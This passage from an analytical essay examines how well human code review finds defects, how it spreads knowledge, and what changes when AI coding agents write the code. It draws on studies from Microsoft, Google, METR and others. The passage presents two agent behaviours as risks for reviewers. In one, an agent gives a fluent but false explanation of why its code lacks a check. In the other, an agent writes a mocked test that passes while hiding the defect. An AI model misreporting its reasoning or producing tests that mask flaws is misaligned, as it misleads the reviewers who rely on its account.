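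Other remedies try to make changes easier to understand. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Tao and Kim in which reviewers understood a change better when it was split into its unrelated parts. Microsoft altered its review tool to show whole files instead of only the edited sections, and let authors tag the files that were central to a change or might affect security. It also built a system that recommends reviewers who already know the files. These measures address the problem programmers complain about most, but Microsoft's engineers described them without saying whether reviewers then found more defects.

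### One defect, step by step

Suppose the online shop introduces discount coupons. The change covers 24 files, and the nineteenth contains this function:

```python
def price_after_coupon(price, code):
    coupon = find_coupon(code)
    return price - coupon.amount
```

It looks up the coupon that matches the customer's code and subtracts its value from the price. Nobody can tell from these lines whether the function is correct, because that depends on `find_coupon`, which another programmer wrote two years ago in a file that is not part of the change:

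```python
def find_coupon(code):
    coupon = all_coupons.get(code)
    if coupon and not coupon.expired:
        return coupon
    return None
```

If the coupon code is valid, `find_coupon` returns the coupon. If the code has expired or the customer has mistyped it, the function returns `None`, Python's equivalent of `null`. `None` has no amount to subtract, so the new function crashes and the customer can't check out. The same three new lines would have worked if the other programmer had chosen to return a coupon worth zero dollars. The author's test passes because it uses a valid coupon.

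The change is large and the reviewer starts at the top of the list, so by the time he reaches this function he has read 18 files and is spending less time on each one. He checks the subtraction, which is right, but doesn't ask what happens if there is no coupon, because he assumes `find_coupon` always finds one. A comment about `None` elsewhere in the change might have prompted him to ask.

Suppose the reviewer does ask. He has never worked on the coupon code, so he doesn't know the answer. The review tool shows only the files the author changed, so he has to open the older file and work out what it does. A colleague who knew that file could skip this step.

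The reviewer knows that `find_coupon` can return `None`, but the new function would still be safe if another part of the program rejected expired codes first. To find out whether one does, he has to keep the `None` in mind while he retraces a coupon code's route through the other files. He approves the change because he remembers that one of the first files he read checked the customer's code, but that file checked only that the code was eight characters long.

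## Knowledge transfer and social signalling in review

Programmers learn partly through code review how each other's functions behave, such as what `find_coupon` returns for an expired code. If the person who wrote `find_coupon` had reviewed the coupon change, she could have pointed out the missing check, and the change's author would have known about it the next time she used the function.

Knowledge transfer is what authors and reviewers learn from each other through review. For example, when a change adds coupons to a shop, the reviewer learns that the coupons exist and how they work. Finding a defect improves the change under review, whereas knowledge transfer improves later changes and can happen even when the change has no defects.

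Social signalling is what colleagues learn from review about a person's competence, care and accountability, and how that person behaves differently because they expect their work to be read. For example, a reviewer who receives three sloppy changes in a row from a programmer learns more about how careful she is than about the software.

Knowledge transfer and social signalling could both reduce the number of defects that reach customers, but neither counts towards the detection rate. An organisation could therefore get more protection from review than the experiments in the previous sections suggest, at least while people write the code.

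### What programmers say they want

In Bacchelli and Bird's survey of programmers at Microsoft, 8% put knowledge transfer first among their reasons for doing reviews, compared with 44% for finding defects. The first-place percentages across all reasons add up to more than 100, so some people evidently put several reasons first. Knowledge transfer was among the top three reasons for 38% of programmers, and finding defects for 78%.

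The survey also listed two closely related reasons. Team awareness, or knowing what colleagues are changing, came first for 9%, and shared code ownership came first for 6%. One developer the researchers watched added his team's mailing list as an optional reviewer so that everyone would hear about his change before he merged it. A manager wanted "backup developers" for parts of the code that only one or two experts understood.

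Learning came up more often in interviews. The interviewers did not ask about it, but 16 of the 17 interviewees mentioned it. One senior developer said that a review was not as good as it could have been if the reviewer learned nothing about that area of the code.

The order of the reasons for code review depends on how researchers ask. *Contemporary Peer Code Review Practices and Associated Benefits* (Bosu, 2015) reports two 2013 surveys, of 287 open-source developers and 416 Microsoft developers. Respondents explained in their own words why review was important. Maintainability came first in both groups, followed by knowledge sharing and then functional defects. Microsoft developers also said that teams often add newcomers to reviews so that the newcomers can learn the code, without expecting them to improve it.

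Learning was one of the original purposes of code review at Google. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, interviewed the early employee who introduced the practice. This employee mainly wanted to force developers to write code that others could understand, and saw finding bugs as a bonus. Review was also meant to ensure that more than one person knew each piece of code, so the company kept that knowledge when somebody left.

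The researchers also asked engineers about a change they had recently submitted. All 44 who replied agreed that review at Google was valuable in general, but only two said that the comments on their change had found a bug. The sample is small, and engineers may value review because it occasionally catches a serious bug. Still, most of them valued it without reporting that it had found a bug in their recent change.

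All of these results are about what people want or believe. They are good evidence that programmers value learning through review, but programmers can value the chance to learn without learning much.

### How much people learn

Review comments contain some direct evidence of teaching. Of the 570 comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified, 12 (2%) pointed the author to documentation or another resource for learning how to solve a problem. This is an undercount, because a comment about a defect can also teach the author something. The figure counts attempts to teach and doesn't measure whether the author remembered the lesson.

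Sadowski and colleagues counted the files that engineers had edited or reviewed during their first 18 months at Google. The median number of files seen rose steadily and was clearly larger than the number edited. They borrowed the method from Rigby and Bird, who had found that including reviewed files substantially increased the number of files developers "know about". But the method measures only exposure to files. The reviewer of the coupon change had 18 files on his screen before he reached the defective one, and the method would count him as knowing all of them.

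Dorner, Mendez and colleagues (2023), in *The upper bound of information diffusion in code review*, object that they know of no evidence that seeing files in review reliably makes developers more fluent in the code. Jacek Czerwonka, a co-author of the paper, had earlier helped to show that useful comments increased as Microsoft's reviewers got to know a part of the code. That finding may be the closest there is to such evidence, though developers' choice of reviewers may explain some of the increase.

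In Google's records, engineers in their first year received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. Sadowski's team suggests that reviewers have fewer questions as engineers become familiar with the code, and that the educational side of review may therefore bring benefits over time. That is plausible, but the difference could have other causes. Engineers also learn by writing code, reviewers may hesitate to question a senior colleague, and some of those who received the most comments may have left the company.

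Dorner and colleagues simulated how far information could spread through code review if everyone learned perfectly. They used real records of who took part in which reviews at Microsoft, Spotify and Trivago, a travel company. In the simulation, a piece of news starts with one person. Everyone who shares a review with that person hears the news, remembers it and passes it on in every later review. If Ana shares a review with Ben, and Ben shares one with Carla, Ana's news can reach Carla through Ben only if Ana and Ben's review happens first.

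In the 2023 paper's simulation, the average participant at Spotify or Trivago could reach 72% to 85% of all participants in the company's reviews within four weeks. At Microsoft, the limit was about 11,000 people. Information typically passed from one person to another in fewer than five reviews and less than five days. *The Capability of Code Review as a Communication Network* (2025) repeats the simulation for open-source projects. These are upper limits on how far information spreads, because real programmers forget things and don't always share what they know. The simulation shows that reviews connect enough people for knowledge to spread widely, but not that any particular piece of knowledge did.

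To observe how information actually spreads, the same group proposes in *Measuring Information Diffusion in Code Review at Spotify* (Dorner, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) to collect every case in which someone discussing one change linked to another. They reason that a person who adds a link by hand is passing on information they consider relevant, which is stronger evidence of spread than having had a file open.

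The researchers then plan to check how far information travels across each link between reviews. For people, they will divide the number who took part in both reviews by the number who took part in either. If Ana and Ben took part in one review, and Ben and Carla in the other, the figure is one third. A low figure means that the information has reached new people, and a figure of one means that it has stayed in the same group. They plan similar comparisons for teams and for parts of the software. If links are rare, or hardly ever cross these boundaries, the theory that review spreads information in this way will need revising. The paper is a registered report, which sets out the method before the researchers analyse the data, so it contains no results. Even results that support the theory would not cover what people learn without saying so, or show that people used what they learned.

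The evidence for knowledge transfer is therefore many people's experience, along with records showing that review gives them plenty of opportunity to learn. How much they learn is still largely unknown. Knowledge transfer matters for defects because reviewers who know the code give deeper feedback on it. If review spreads that familiarity, it also affects how many defects reviewers find later.

### Reputations

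Bosu also used his surveys to ask how review affects what colleagues think of each other. (He and Jeffrey Carver published part of the open-source results in 2013.) Respondents compared someone whose code they regularly reviewed, or who reviewed theirs, with a colleague they had known for some time but rarely reviewed. They used a seven-point scale to rate which of the two people better fit statements about trust, reliability, expertise and friendship. Review improved perceptions of expertise the most, which makes sense because reviewers see how a colleague solves problems.

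The answers are self-reports, and people may have chosen to review with colleagues they already respected. *How Do Social Interaction Networks Influence Peer Impressions Formation?* uses records from the WikiMedia project instead. It compares code review with other ways open-source developers meet online, such as mailing lists and comments on bugs, and concludes that review offers the best conditions for forming impressions because participants interact often and the interactions are less concentrated on a few people. Like the file counts at Google, this is evidence only that the opportunity exists.

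Bosu found that open-source developers rely more on an author's reputation and their relationship with the author when they review code, while developers at Microsoft pay more attention to expertise and how much effort the review will take. In a separate analysis of open-source projects, authors with a better reputation got feedback sooner, got through review faster and had more of their changes accepted, while newcomers waited longest.

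Being more lenient with established developers could be a sensible use of reviewers' limited time, since these developers may well submit better code, but it could also let their mistakes through. Bosu's data show that reputation is associated with faster acceptance, but not whether the leniency was justified.

### Taking care because someone will read it

An author who expects a colleague to read her code may check it more carefully before submitting it. One of Bosu's respondents at Microsoft said, "If you know someone is going to look at you, you dress better." The respondent added that programmers who expect questions about a decision either don't make it or prepare to defend it. A manager in Bacchelli and Bird's survey thought that the discipline of explaining code to colleagues raised the standard of the code, and that this process might matter more than the result.

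This preventive effect reduces defects before a reviewer sees the code. In a hypothetical example, a programmer who expects no review submits 20 defects in a year. If she knows that a colleague will read her changes, she rereads them first and fixes four, which leaves 16. The reviewer finds eight of those and misses the other eight. Review has kept 12 defects out of the product, but the company's review records include only the eight that the reviewer found.

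The experiments described earlier could not detect whether review makes authors more careful, because the researchers chose the defects themselves and put them in front of reviewers. Review comments can't show this either. If authors became more careful, reviewers would have fewer defects to comment on, and review would look less useful.

The effect probably has limits. Rereading helps with mistakes the author can recognise, such as `> 50` where the shop promised `>= 50`. It helps less with the coupon defect, which the author may not have known to look for. Many of the comments in Bosu's survey concern readability, where an author can easily imagine a colleague's reaction. The effect also depends on authors believing that somebody will read their code, which programmers have reason to doubt if their changes are always approved without comment.

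*Engagement in Code Review* (2025), an interview study with software engineers, reports that engineers felt accountable, both individually and as a team, when colleagues reviewed their code, and that this worked like a social contract. They also cared about being read for reasons of personal integrity and recognition for high standards. This supports the idea that authors care what reviewers think, but neither the interviews nor the surveys measured how many defects that concern prevents. A company could measure this by telling authors at random whether a colleague will review their next change, then counting the defects in what they submit.

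### If an agent writes the change

Suppose an agent writes the coupon change on a programmer's instruction, and the programmer submits it under her own name. The change is missing the same check, but this time the reviewer happens to know about `find_coupon` and explains the problem in a comment.

If the programmer had written the code herself, she would probably remember the reviewer's explanation. An agent can correct the code in response to the comment, but that does not by itself change the underlying model, so the agent may make the same mistake in its next task. The programmer learns something only if she reads the comment and works out what it means, rather than pasting it into the agent's window and submitting whatever comes back.

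The agent also has no standing among colleagues to protect. Instructing it to write code that will survive a strict review might help, but through the instruction rather than any concern for reputation. If its work doesn't depend on who will read it, the preventive effect has to come from the programmer. In the earlier example, she would have to find those four defects by checking the agent's code. If she doesn't, all 20 go to the reviewer, who still finds half, so ten escape instead of eight, an increase of 25%. A company that judges review by how well it worked with human authors may therefore expect too much of it, even if agents' first drafts contain no more defects than people's.

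A reviewer also learns less from the author's name when an agent wrote the code. A reviewer who knows that a colleague is strong on databases but careless about unusual inputs can decide where to look. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) argues that reviewers can learn a human author's strengths and weaknesses, whereas a language model's competence is uneven and partly random. The paper gives this as part of its reason for studying new review workflows, not as a finding. If a programmer who has worked on the checkout for ten years submits an agent-written change, her name may even mislead the reviewer into checking it less carefully, although the agent lacked her knowledge of the checkout.

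Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to sort 3,100 engineering articles and Reddit threads, then built a theory of how agents affect review. The theory includes the concern that developers will stop building the understanding that review used to demand. The researchers treat the articles and threads as arguments rather than verified facts. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, a newsletter article from the developer-productivity vendor DX, reports a similar warning from the team behind RADAR, Meta's system for automatically reviewing lower-risk changes. The team says that knowledge transfer could suffer as automation expands and that organisations should monitor it. Neither source measures whether knowledge transfer has declined.

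### Replies to the argument

One argument is that using AI changes nothing for the person who submits the code, because her name is still on it and her colleagues will blame her if it fails. Developers seem to want it this way. According to Houck, earlier research found that they explicitly did not want AI to take final accountability or merge changes on its own.

Some evidence suggests that engineers still feel responsible for their code when language models enter the process. In *Engagement in Code Review*, engineers whose code was reviewed by a language model still felt accountable, but to their own professional standards rather than to their colleagues. The AI in that study reviewed code rather than writing it. When an agent writes the code and a colleague reviews it, another person still sees what the engineer submits, so more of the accountability to colleagues may remain.

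The effect of accountability is less clear. A programmer can avoid mistakes by writing code carefully, but if an agent wrote it, she has to find them by reading, and the experiments suggest that even attentive readers miss about half. Her check is worth having, but responsibility alone doesn't make her a better reader. She may also take a defect less seriously if she can blame the agent. None of the surveys or interviews tests whether people check agents' code more carefully when their name is on it.

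Another reply is that reviewers still learn the code, whoever wrote it. This is reasonable up to a point. A colleague who reads the coupon change learns how coupons work, and the submitter can learn by reading it too. As with human-written code, the evidence for this learning is mostly testimony and counts of files seen.

For knowledge to spread, though, someone besides the submitter has to read the change. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent-written changes in public GitHub projects were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agent-written changes also attracted less discussion, even relative to their length. The researchers warn that the comparison depends on whether the person who invoked the agent counts as an author or an independent reviewer. Counting her as a reviewer raises the share of agent-written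 changes classed as reviewed, even though no additional person has read the code.

A reviewer may also learn less from discussing code that an agent wrote. Bacchelli and Bird cite an earlier Microsoft study by Sutherland and Venolia, which found that the most substantial part of review discussions was explaining the reasons for a design. A programmer who wrote the coupon function herself can say why she subtracted the discount there and not at the final total, but if an agent made that decision, she may have to guess or ask the agent. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* notes that reviewers accept such changes without being able to see the model's reasoning.

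The most practical response is to write corrections down for the agent. Many coding agents load a file of standing instructions at the start of each task, and the team could add a line such as "`find_coupon` returns `None` for expired or unknown codes, so check the result before using it." This has one advantage over teaching a person, which is that the line would be available in every later task, for every programmer who uses the file, even after the reviewer changed jobs.

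It is unclear whether this works for agents, because the studies of learning through review all studied people. A team could test it by recording how often agents repeat a mistake before and after someone adds a line about it to the file. Someone also has to notice when an instruction becomes wrong and update it, for example if another programmer later changes `find_coupon` to return a coupon worth zero dollars. A line that corrects the agent teaches the team only if people read it, so a reviewer who has never opened the file or the coupon code is no better prepared for the next change that uses `find_coupon`.

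## What changes when an AI agent wrote the code

Nearly all the detection rates described so far come from code that people wrote. These rates are a good guide for agent-written changes only if agents make mistakes that reviewers can recognise, and if reviewers read the code at least as carefully as they would a colleague's. Researchers have compared human and AI code on a large scale and tracked reviewers' eyes as they read code labelled as AI-generated, but they have done much less to measure how many of an agent's defects reviewers find.

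### Defects in AI-written code

The largest comparisons use static analysis tools, which scan code for suspicious patterns without running it. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, paired each of 787,562 functions from open-source projects in Python, Java and C with versions that three language models wrote from its description. The models' functions were about half as long and had about half as many branches (points where a program chooses between paths).

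The tools also flagged different problems in human code and the models' code. Human code had more of the issues typical of old, much-altered programs, while the models' code had simple, repetitive ones, such as inputs that a function never uses. In Python and Java, the models' code produced more security warnings, and more severe ones. In C, the human code had more of the severe warnings about memory safety.

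The comparison is not quite even, because the human functions came from working projects, where programmers may have spent years repairing them, while the models wrote first drafts without seeing the rest of the program. Some of the extra length in the human code may be checks added after failures. Improta and colleagues worry that compact AI code leaves out error handling and unusual cases, which is what went wrong in the coupon function.

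The main comparison also used old models, including GPT-3.5. An earlier version of the research, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), used old models too and covered more than 500,000 samples. On average, the models produced about 4,000 fewer defective functions than people in Python but 22,000 more in Java. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and likewise found reports of both better and worse code.

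Improta's team also tested one much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. The tools flagged defects in about two-thirds of its answers and security problems in about one-third. The team drew these tasks from a set it had chosen for being prone to problems, so the model would probably do better on ordinary work. Still, the result shows that newer models write code with the same sorts of flaws.

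Static analysis warnings are also a poor measure of functional defects. An unused input may do no harm, and no static analysis tool could flag `> 50` in the delivery function, because it has no access to what the shop promised its customers.

*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) examined actual bugs, though again from early models. It sorted 333 of them into ten patterns and surveyed developers, who found most of the patterns easy to diagnose. The exceptions were misinterpretation, where the model solves a different problem from the one it was given, and missing corner cases. These two patterns were the most common and most resembled human mistakes. Both of the online shop's defects would fit them. Reading "50 or more" as "more than 50" is a misinterpretation, and an expired coupon is a corner case.

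If that still holds for today's agents, reviewers can apply their existing skills to agent-written code, but will have the most trouble with the kinds of defect they already miss in each other's code.

### Agents' changes in real projects

Agents now work inside existing projects, where they can read the surrounding code and run the tests before submitting anything. Many researchers study them through AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 agent-written changes from 116,211 GitHub projects, according to *VeeReview* (2026).

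In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) used this dataset to find 2,275 merged agent-written changes and compared them with 2,275 merged human changes from the same Python projects. They divided the time each project had used agents into four periods and took equal numbers of agent and human changes from each period. They used SZZ, the algorithm from the Mozilla study, to find which changes had caused later bugs.

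In every period, a smaller share of the agents' changes than of people's had introduced a bug. The difference was tiny throughout and statistically significant only in the last period. This is the strongest evidence against the worry that reviewers miss agents' defects more often than people's.

The two groups of changes probably involved different kinds of work. In these projects, people used agents mainly for documentation, testing and updating dependencies (other people's code that a program relies on). In a hypothetical example, 10% of human changes to a program's logic cause a bug, compared with 15% of agent changes to logic, and 1% of documentation changes cause one whoever writes them. If 80% of human changes but only 40% of agent changes alter the logic, and the rest are documentation, then 8.2% of human changes and 6.6% of agent changes cause bugs. The agents look safer overall,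 even though their changes to logic are 1.5 times as likely to cause a bug.

The comparison also leaves out everything reviewers rejected. Agents may have submitted more defects than people, with reviewers catching the excess, or they may have submitted fewer. Either would be good for an organisation, but only the first would be evidence of reviewers' ability. As before, SZZ also misses defects of omission, such as a missing check for `None`.

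The agents' record improved between the second and third periods. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that better agents or more experienced reviewers could explain this, but people had also had less time to find bugs in the newer changes. The newest changes date from November 2025, so the result may not apply to the agents of 2026.

### What maintainers reject

Ag
ents' changes are often rejected, which might seem a more direct sign that reviewers are catching mistakes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 agent-written changes in popular projects, and 39% were rejected. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found a rejection rate of 46% for bug fixes by four well-known agents. An earlier study, described in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), found that changes programmers made with Claude Code were merged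 less often than their own changes to the same projects.

Many rejections of agent-written changes have little to do with defects. Sometimes the reviewer abandons the change, or somebody else has already done the work. Mazloomzadeh's team cites a hand-checked sample in which only 35.7% of the rejected changes were rejected because the agent had not completed its task correctly. In the team's own data, merge rates ranged from 38% for the agent Devin to 90% for OpenAI's Codex. How people used each agent may explain as much of that gap as the quality of its code.

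METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, ran a more controlled study (METR, 2026). It took solutions that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to resolve real problems from open-source projects and an automated grader tests the results. Four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from three projects and said whether they would merge them. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each change.

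Maintainers disagree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR scored the models relative to that figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Maintainers refused some of the changes over style or the project's conventions. They refused others because they judged that the change did not fix the problem or that it broke other code. In those cases, the reviewers caught functional defects that the tests had missed, and they did so without a label identifying the code as AI-written.

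The study has limits as evidence for the second condition. Nobody had a complete list of the defects, so METR could not say how many the maintainers missed among the changes they accepted. These reviewers were experts in the code, and the tasks were small, with original human solutions averaging about 17 lines. METR also stresses that the models had one attempt each and could not revise their work after feedback, which human programmers usually do. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models might do better.

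### Fewer clues

Passing tests and tidy code reassure a reviewer, with some reason when the author is human, because a programmer who doesn't understand part of the system often leaves signs, such as a clumsy workaround or a vague name. Early models left signs too. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) describes research on OpenAI's original Codex model that found duplicated blocks, irrelevant helper functions and names that suggested the wrong algorithm.

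A newer agent can write neat, conventional code even when the code doesn't do what the task requires. In METR's study, the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. Neater code is easier to maintain, but it has fewer untidy passages to make a reviewer slow down.

Tests become less informative if the agent writes them as well. An earlier study that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite found that 23% of agents' commits (saved sets of edits) altered test files, compared with 13% of people's. Agents were also more likely to add or alter mocks, which are stand-ins for other parts of the program. Suppose the agent that wrote the coupon function adds this test:

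```python
@patch("checkout.find_coupon", return_value=Coupon(amount=10))
def test_price_after_coupon(fake):
    assert price_after_coupon(60, "SPRING") == 50
```

The first line replaces the real `find_coupon` with a mock that always returns a ten-dollar coupon. The test checks that a 60-dollar order then costs 50 dollars, and it passes. It would also pass for an expired code, because the real `find_coupon`, which returns `None` in that case, never runs. The agent wrote both the code and the test as if there were always a coupon.

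People write tests like this too, but an agent can produce dozens of them in a few minutes, and a long list of passed tests looks like strong evidence. One developer in the experiment by Khojah and colleagues expected linters (simple static analysis tools) and tests to catch a person's mistakes, but thought AI-written code might pass both and still be wrong.

Reviewers could lose clues such as untidiness, but none of the experiments tests how much they rely on them. Untidiness was never a reliable guide, as the delivery function was neat when a person wrote it.

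### Reading code that carries an AI label

Khojah's team tested whether reviewers make up for the missing clues by reading agents' code more carefully. The 32 participants, from 20 organisations, each spent up to ten minutes on each of four Python files, which averaged 77 lines. In two of the files, a comment attributed one or two passages to CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool, and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them.

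People had written all of the code before ChatGPT existed. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw the same passage without one. Any consistent difference in how they read it therefore came from the label, not the code.

An eye tracker recorded fixations and saccades. Fixations are moments when the eye rests on one spot for more than a fifth of a second, and their total duration shows how long someone spent taking in a passage. Saccades are the jumps between fixations, and short ones suggest line-by-line reading while long ones suggest skimming.

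Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, especially when the code was complex. They spent about five extra seconds on a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and 15 extra seconds on a 25-line passage, an increase of 60%. The label made little difference for very short passages. The length of participants' eye jumps did not change, which the researchers take to mean that they read no more thoroughly, although many said afterwards that they had.

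The experiment did not measure how many defects people found. The researchers planted faults in the files only to make the task realistic, and they told participants that nobody would score their performance. Longer reading could still help people find defects. In Baum's experiment, review time was the best predictor of how many defects a person found, and Khojah's team cites a study that linked longer fixations on faulty code with finding more bugs.

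It is also unclear whether suspicion caused the extra reading. Only the labelled version came with a prompt, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review. Some of them repeatedly looked back and forth between it and the code, which may explain part of the extra time. An experiment with a label but no prompt could separate the effect of suspicion from that of the prompt.

Khojah and colleagues describe two earlier eye-tracking studies. Bertram's team found in 2020 that reviewers who believed a change was machine-generated looked less at the code and more at the tests. As in the newer experiment, the length of their eye jumps did not change. Tang's team watched developers check and repair code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. Those who knew Copilot had written the code searched more and switched more often between code and comments.

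These studies suggest that people react to an AI label, but not always usefully. Shifting attention from the code to the tests makes sense if a person wrote the tests independently, but if the agent wrote them, as in the coupon example, the reviewer is reading a test that hides the defect instead of the defective line. Khojah's participants had no tests, which may be partly why they spent the time on the code.

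Of the 32 people, 20 reported applying the same standards to all the code, and 12 said they changed theirs. People who trusted AI more expected sound logic and concentrated on readability and conventions, while those who trusted it less concentrated on whether the logic was right. One test manager, who trusted AI-written code more than human code, said he would give it close attention only if he had time to spare, but he spent longer looking at the passages labelled as AI-written.

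Developers who distrust AI-generated code don't always check it carefully. Gəruslu and colleagues quote an industry report in which 96% of developers did not fully trust such code, but fewer than half consistently verified it. Reviewers tend to find what they are looking for, so an organisation would do better to tell them to check the logic of an agent's code than to tell them to be careful.

### The missing experiment

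No published experiment appears to have measured how many defects professional reviewers find in changes that a coding agent wrote. The closest is OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), in which paid contractors looked for bugs deliberately inserted into code. Although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each task, they caught far fewer of those bugs than language models did.

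This result is discouraging for human reviewers, but it is not conclusive. The contractors knew Python, but some lacked knowledge the tasks required, such as how to use a particular library. They were not reviewing a colleague's change to a system they worked on. An inserted bug may also differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself, especially if the model's own mistake appears in the code, the comments and the tests.

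A better experiment would give agents and programmers the same tasks in the same project, and use extensive hidden tests to find the defects in what they submitted. Reviewers could then read both sets of changes without knowing whether an agent or a programmer wrote them. Another group could review the agents' changes labelled as AI-written, to show whether the extra attention helps reviewers find more defects. Until somebody does this, claims that reviewers are better or worse at checking agents' code are guesses.

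### Asking an agent why

When a reviewer asks a human author about the code, the answer can include facts that aren't in the code. Even from "I hadn't thought of that", the reviewer learns where the defect is.

Like a human author, an agent will answer when a reviewer asks why it wrote a line, often fluently. But a language model generates its explanation from the text in its context, which may be little more than the finished code. It can therefore give a sensible reason for a line even if that reason played no part in writing it. For example, if asked why the coupon function has no check for `None`, an agent might give the plausible but false answer that `find_coupon` has already validated the coupon code.

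People also invent reasons after the fact, and an agent that still has a record of its work may give a more accurate account. A reviewer is safest treating an agent's explanation as a claim about the program that he can check. Here the claim is useful because it names the function to open. If the reviewer accepts it without checking, as he might accept the word of a colleague who wrote `find_coupon`, the explanation makes the defect harder to find.

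### Prompts and plans

The prompt is better evidence of intent because somebody wrote it before the code existed. In one file from Khojah's experiment, the prompt was for a formula to convert Celsius to Kelvin. The code did so, but the description inside the function gave the target unit as Fahrenheit. A reviewer with only the function would have to work out whether the code or the description was wrong, while the prompt shows that it was the description.

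Of the 14 participants who used the prompts, five treated them as requirements and checked whether the code did what the prompt asked. Seven treated them as documentation and read them to find out what the code was for, and two did both. One participant who compared the code with the prompt noticed a mismatch and asked whether the author had intended it. The researchers recommend storing prompts alongside the code so that reviewers can view them on demand, with the full conversation if there was more than one prompt.

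Comparing the prompt with the code should help most when the agent has misinterpreted the prompt. If the prompt asks for free delivery on orders of 50 dollars or more and the code has `> 50`, a reviewer can see the conflict without knowing anything else about the shop. But if the programmer mistakenly typed "over 50 dollars" in the prompt, the code matches it, and the comparison gives the reviewer false reassurance.

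Prompts are less helpful for finding missing corner cases. A prompt such as "subtract the coupon's value from the price" doesn't mention expired codes, because the programmer wasn't thinking about them. The agent had to decide what to do about them without instructions, and the prompt doesn't show what it decided.

Many agents can write a plan before coding, which could fill part of this gap if it listed the agent's assumptions. A line such as "Assumes that `find_coupon` always returns a coupon" would give the reviewer something specific to check. It might work as a reminder, like the comment about `null` in Spadini's experiment. But an agent may not list the assumption that matters, and reading a long plan leaves less time to review the code. A confidently worded plan could also lead the reviewer to see the problem as the agent did.

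None of these studies measures whether reviewers find more defects when they are given the prompt or plan. Attaching the prompt takes little effort, so it is worth doing anyway. Requiring a long plan with every change is harder to justify without evidence.

### Whether the ability carries over

Reviewers can still find defects in code that an agent wrote. The maintainers in METR's study recognised functional defects that the tests had missed. Merged agent-written changes seem to cause bugs about as often as human-written ones, at least in the mix of work that people gave to agents in 2025. Models also write shorter functions, which may be easier to read.

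The second condition is therefore plausible but unproven. We can reasonably assume that a reviewer finds about half of the functional defects in a small agent-written change, as with human code, but there is no good evidence for assuming more. The rate could well be lower where the agent also wrote the tests and nobody can explain its choices. The most worrying changes are those like the coupon one, where the code is neat, the tests pass, and the fact that would expose the defect is in a file that neither the prompt nor the change mentions.

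## Whether human reviewers can keep up

The third condition is that reviewers read enough of the changes. A reviewer has some chance of finding the missing check in the coupon change only if they read it. Agents make this condition harder to meet because they let each programmer submit more changes for the same reviewers to read.

### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed records come from the company that He and colleagues studied, which sells a customer-support platform to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged changes per engineer per month. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use. The share of changes carrying the company's "created by AI" label rose from almost none in January 2024, when the data begin, to about 90% in April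 2026, when they end.

The company reached its target. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The number of active developers also grew, so the total number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, which left each reviewer with about twice as many changes on average.

| Share of all changes | Before | By the end |
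|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Substantive review (a human comment) | About 39% | About 21% |
| AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

These are shares of a growing total. For every 1,000 changes the company used to produce, it now produced 3,100. The number with a human comment therefore rose from about 390 to about 650, while the number that no human reviewed rose ninefold, from 110 to about 990. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals.

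During 2025, the time from first saved edit to merge rose to at least 66 hours for the slowest tenth of the company's changes. This figure fell in early 2026 because a smaller share of changes received a substantive review, which took longer. Reviewers had not caught up. Among changes with a substantive review, the equivalent figure was about 63 hours before the increase in volume, 114 at its peak and still about 73 in 2026.

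The fall in human coverage was partly deliberate. Late in the study, the company decided that some changes did not need human reviewers and began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. The fall also reflects reviewers running out of time.

### What the study can attribute to AI

He et al. compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Simply comparing developers who used AI with those who did not would have been misleading, because early adopters already submitted far more changes than their colleagues. As a simplified example, if a developer went from 20 changes a month to 26 while those colleagues went from 20 to 22, the researchers would attribute four of the six extra changes to AI.

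Developers started using AI at different times, which helps to separate its effect from events that affected everyone, such as the announcement of the target. The researchers' main estimate is that AI had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 by April 2026. Roughly 12 percentage points of that increase came as soon as the developer started using AI. The rest built up with use and is less certain, because productive people may use AI more. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates of the average effect, one of which was not statistically significant. AI probably caused a good part of the extra volume, but how much is unclear.

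The evidence that AI caused the fall in human review is weaker, because He and colleagues only describe a trend at one company, with no similar company for comparison.

They also compared AI-labelled changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. This comparison is correlational too, because developers may have given AI the safer tasks. After the target was announced, AI-labelled changes received about 9% more human comments, took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge, and were no less likely to have a human review. These results are reassuring about how reviewers treat agents' code, and suggest that the volume of changes reduced scrutiny of changes in general.

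### Reverts and follow-up fixes

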